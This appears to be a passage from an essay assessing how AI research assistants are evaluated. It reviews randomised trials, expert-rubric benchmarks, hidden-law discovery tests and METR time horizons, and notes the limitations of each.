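Software trials are directly relevant to research that is mostly programming, as much AI research is, but less informative about literature searches or laboratory work. A programmer can run tests and ask a colleague to review the code, whereas a researcher may not learn for months that a report misread a paper. But researchers often use assistants in fields they don't know well, where an assistant has more to offer than it did to programmers working on familiar code.

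### Trials in scientific work

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran by far the largest trial of AI help for scientists. In 2024 they randomly chose half of 31,020 recent preprints and emailed AI feedback to their authors. Over the following month, those papers had 12.55% more revisions than the others, which amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers.

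The average includes authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. The control group received no email, so a reminder about the paper could explain part of the increase. Wang and colleagues found no clear rise in superficial edits and some signs of more substantive ones, but they didn't measure whether the revised papers were more correct. The trial therefore shows that AI feedback can change what researchers do, but not that it improves their results.

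*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a narrower study, measured both accuracy and time as clinical research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols with and without AI. They were much faster with AI, and their work was more accurate and complete by about half a standard deviation. At that difference, a random AI-assisted extraction would score higher than a random unassisted one about 65% of the time. Most participants also said they preferred working with the assistant, so for this task their preference matched the gains in speed and accuracy. Extraction is easier to judge than a new hypothesis because people can check the answers against a document.

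Two other studies rely on memory. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) asked 13 climate scientists how many hours their contribution to a report would have taken without AI and how much the assistant had sped them up. The options included no speed-up, two to three times faster and several higher ranges, but nothing between one and two times, so someone who had worked 30% faster had no accurate answer. *Dr. Claw* (2026), which presents a workspace for AI-assisted research, describes a comparison with seven doctoral researchers across ideas, experiments and writing. Raters score the output of each stage without knowing which tools produced it. Live logs record the time spent with Dr. Claw, but the participants recall how long similar work took without AI. Given how far the programmers in Becker and colleagues' study misjudged their own speed, such estimates are weak evidence of time saved.

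### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of points that a grader checks one by one. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from reports published by experts. One criterion is that the report being graded attributes the loss of workers in small cities to a mismatch in the kinds of jobs. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the tasks and criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports.

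OpenAI's Deep Research, running on o3, came first with 45.4%, followed by Google's system on Gemini 3 Pro with 44.6%. All eight systems scored far higher on presentation (75% to 92%) than on finding the necessary information (23% to 40%). Tongyi Deep Research came last overall with 29.9% but beat three other systems on presentation. A reader who can't tell what a report has left out could easily overrate such a system.

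Li and colleagues interpret the scores as a large gap between AI systems and human experts. The comparison exaggerates this gap because the criteria were taken from the expert reports, which therefore satisfy nearly all of them. Another expert writing independently on the same topic would probably also miss many of the criteria. A system also gets no credit for a correct finding that the expert report lacks. The benchmark leaves out questions that depend on physical experiments, so it covers the same early stages of research as the voting platforms.

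DRACO comes closer to weighting errors by severity. Across its 100 tasks, 415 of the 3,934 criteria subtract points. Outside medicine, the penalties are typically 10 to 25 points. A dangerous medical recommendation can lose 500 points, while no correct statement earns more than 20, a difference that a pairwise vote can't record.

However, a report's score can't fall below zero, which limits the effect of even the largest penalty. Suppose one system scores 75% on 90% of tasks and zero on the rest because of 500-point errors, while another scores 68% on 98% of tasks and zero on the rest for the same reason. The first averages 67.5% and the second 66.6%, so the more dangerous system ranks higher. Most criteria also describe facts that a report should include, so a false statement that nobody anticipated may not lower the score.

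### Tasks with checkable outcomes

Another approach is to hide the answer and see whether a system can discover it. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funder ARIA, did this with five simulated worlds based loosely on physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect. Each world follows about five invented laws, which differ from Earth's so that a model can't rely on memory. The AI system has up to 24 hours to plan experiments, use simulated instruments and submit a theory.

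GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the subject, even when the answers are objective.

This test covers running experiments and interpreting results, which the voting platforms leave out. But it doesn't penalise false laws. A system that finds three laws and invents two gets the same score as one that reports only the three, although the invented laws could do serious harm in real research. The published score also uses the best of three attempts in each world, while a researcher who runs a system once can't count on getting its best attempt. Rowstron and Chadha plan to penalise false claims in later versions.

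### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

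A system with a horizon of 20 hours succeeds on only half of tasks of that length, so delegating one saves an average of 10 hours, not 20, before checking. A three-hour check that reliably identifies failures reduces the gain to 7 hours. If checking takes 10 hours, or failures go unnoticed, there may be no gain.

The general trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Equal ratios on the time scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian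 (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Research often lacks the clear success criteria that these tasks have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that AI performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. The November report added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful.

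*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on other benchmarks into time horizons. The gap is still a strong reason not to treat a horizon on test tasks as the length of research project a system can complete.

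### Where these measures meet expert preferences

Of these measures, only rubrics have been compared directly with expert preferences. Hwang and colleagues ranked six systems by a rubric-based benchmark and by experts' preferences for the same reports, and found only moderate agreement between the two rankings. A few deep-research products also appear, in some version, on LitReview Arena and on the two rubric benchmarks described above.

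| Developer | LitReview Arena, overall utility | DeepResearch Bench II | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1286 | 38.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen | 1117 | 39.3% | – |
| OpenAI | 874 | 45.4% | 52.1% |
| Google | – | 44.6% | 59.0% |

DeepResearch Bench II ranks the first three in the opposite order to LitReview Arena's experts. With only three products, a reversal would happen by chance one time in six, and the versions and topics differ. Like the experts, DRACO ranks Perplexity's product above OpenAI's, but Perplexity built the benchmark. However, DRACO drew on requests that had left Perplexity's users dissatisfied and sent tasks back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90%, and both choices worked against the company's own product. The rubric benchmarks' rankings differ from each other as much as either differs from the experts' ranking, so a mismatch doesn't show that the experts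 are wrong.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Direct comparison with expert preferences between AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rubrics | Whether a report contains the points that experts consider necessary | Correct points outside the rubric and most unexpected errors | Hwang and colleagues, six systems |
| Checkable outcomes | Whether the system found the right answer | The choice of question, and sometimes false claims | Apparently none |
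| Time horizons | The length of well-defined tasks that a system can complete | Checking time and the damage from failures | Apparently none |
| Randomised trials | Time, and sometimes accuracy, with and without AI | Differences between assistants, if everyone uses the same tools | Apparently none |

Si and colleagues compared judgments made before and after the research was done, but with only one AI system. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned assistants with different expert ratings to researchers with real projects and measured how long the work took, including checking, and whether the results were correct.
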